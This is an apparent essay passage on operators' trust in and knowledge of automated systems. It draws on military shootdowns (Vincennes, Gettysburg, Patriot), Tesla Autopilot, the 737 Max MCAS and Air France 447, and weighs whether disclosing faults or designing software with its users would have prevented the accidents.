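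On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although AEGIS correctly showed it climbing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present this as the opposite of the Patriot error, because people trained to be sceptical of a system failed to use its correct output. They also write that AEGIS had identified the aircraft as civilian. However, the official investigation's findings, as Ding describes them in *Machine Failing* (2024), support only the claim that AEGIS showed the aircraft climbing.

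The crew may never have knowingly rejected the system's data, although the case resembles algorithm aversion. Ding points out that the display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle with Iranian boats. They may have mistaken the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

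According to another reconstruction, the confusion came from the track numbers that AEGIS gives to aircraft. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy plane instead of the airliner.

Trusting AEGIS more would not have helped the crew avoid any of these mistakes. If they had known that track numbers could change, they might have checked which aircraft they were asking about. An alert when the number changed would have been better, because they had only about four minutes between first detecting the airliner and deciding to fire.

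### A fault that the watch did not know about

On 22 December 2024, the AEGIS cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy investigation released in December 2025 found that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship missile and that the sailors on watch did not know the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system was not working.

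Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as attributing the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and a data link were working. Both had been failing on and off for weeks. The 1991 manual warned that IFF can fail, but the watch on the Gettysburg needed to know that it had failed that night. Although this finding concerns an automated weapon system rather than AI advice, operators of both need to know about current failures as well as possible ones.

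A fault message on the operators' screens might well have changed the outcome. But the investigators found many other problems. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, an early-warning aircraft had radar trouble, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The investigators still held the commanding officer responsible, judging that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available.

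### Drivers and pilots

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Tesla's Autopilot to show what happens when people overestimate a system. Autopilot assists drivers, who must stay attentive throughout, but Tesla's marketing of a related feature, "Full Self-Driving", suggests that it does much more than assist a driver. Drivers take no test before using these features, and software updates can add new functions with notes that are easy to skip.

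In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role.

Mistaken belief probably explains some but not all of this misuse. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in the weeks before the 2016 crash and admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in messages and calls. He added that this was "not a recommended use". Like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator, he could state the rule but had not followed it.

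NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it made the alerts more prominent and had the software suspend the steering feature if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. These measures changed the interface but not what drivers know about the system's limits. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation that covered the update.

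Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, and Airbus and Boeing have chosen different ways to share control with them. Airbus software sets limits that a pilot can't exceed, while Boeing's warns the pilot but allows an override. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita think either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots.

Boeing communicated poorly with pilots about MCAS, software that it added to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls. Two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The case for disclosure is stronger here than with Tesla's Autopilot, because pilots can't plan for the actions of software they don't know about. But US investigators also found that the pilots did not respond to MCAS as Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed. A better manual would have informed the pilots, but they might still not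 have responded that way.

On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the problem was instead too many messages. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The computer correctly warned of the stall, but the pilots had to pick out that warning from many others. They may also have had little practice with stalls, because the automation normally prevented them. Knowing more about the automation's limits would not have made up for a lack of practice.

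### Software developed without its operators

Ding argues instead that the decisive mistakes behind the military accidents came years earlier, when officials and contractors developed the software. The US military has typically used a "waterfall" process. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. As a result, confusing displays remain, developers overlook ways operators will use the system, and known faults go uncorrected.

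The altitude display on the Vincennes fits this account well. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of rising or falling altitude. He recalls that the Navy spent only a single meeting of a few hours reviewing the software requirements. Ding finds the same pattern in the touch-screen steering of the USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy asked its crews about the controls only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

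Ding doubts that even more experienced Patriot crews could have done much better, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. Hawley's 2007 report supports part of this argument. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the Patriot's known labelling errors, but its testers never checked whether they could.

Even if Ding is right that telling operators about a fault is a poor substitute for removing it, one of Ding's examples suggests that it can be a useful stopgap. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. A timing error had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. A one-line instruction to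 restart the computer regularly might have prevented the failure. These operators would have had hours to act on it, unlike the crew who shot down the Tornado.

The military used the waterfall process for so much of its software that the process alone also can't explain why some systems have accidents and others don't. Ding's one contrasting case is the software the US Air Force used to plan flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users from early on, and when the software had trouble handling the number of flights, they made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a planning error would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

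### What case reports cannot show

The British board named eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the rules for firing, the aircraft's route and the missing IFF reply. Changing any one of them might or might not have saved the aircraft. No other crew faced the same approach with better information, so there is no comparison to show whether disclosure would have prevented the loss.

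Investigators also know the outcome of the accident. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. According to a spokeswoman cited in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

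The most serious gap is that inquiries start from failures. The Defense Science Board's public summary covers the two occasions in 2003 when a Patriot's wrong label led to the loss of an aircraft, but it doesn't count the times crews held their fire despite a wrong label. Crews may have believed every wrong label, or they may have held their fire on 200 others and so caught about 99% of the errors.
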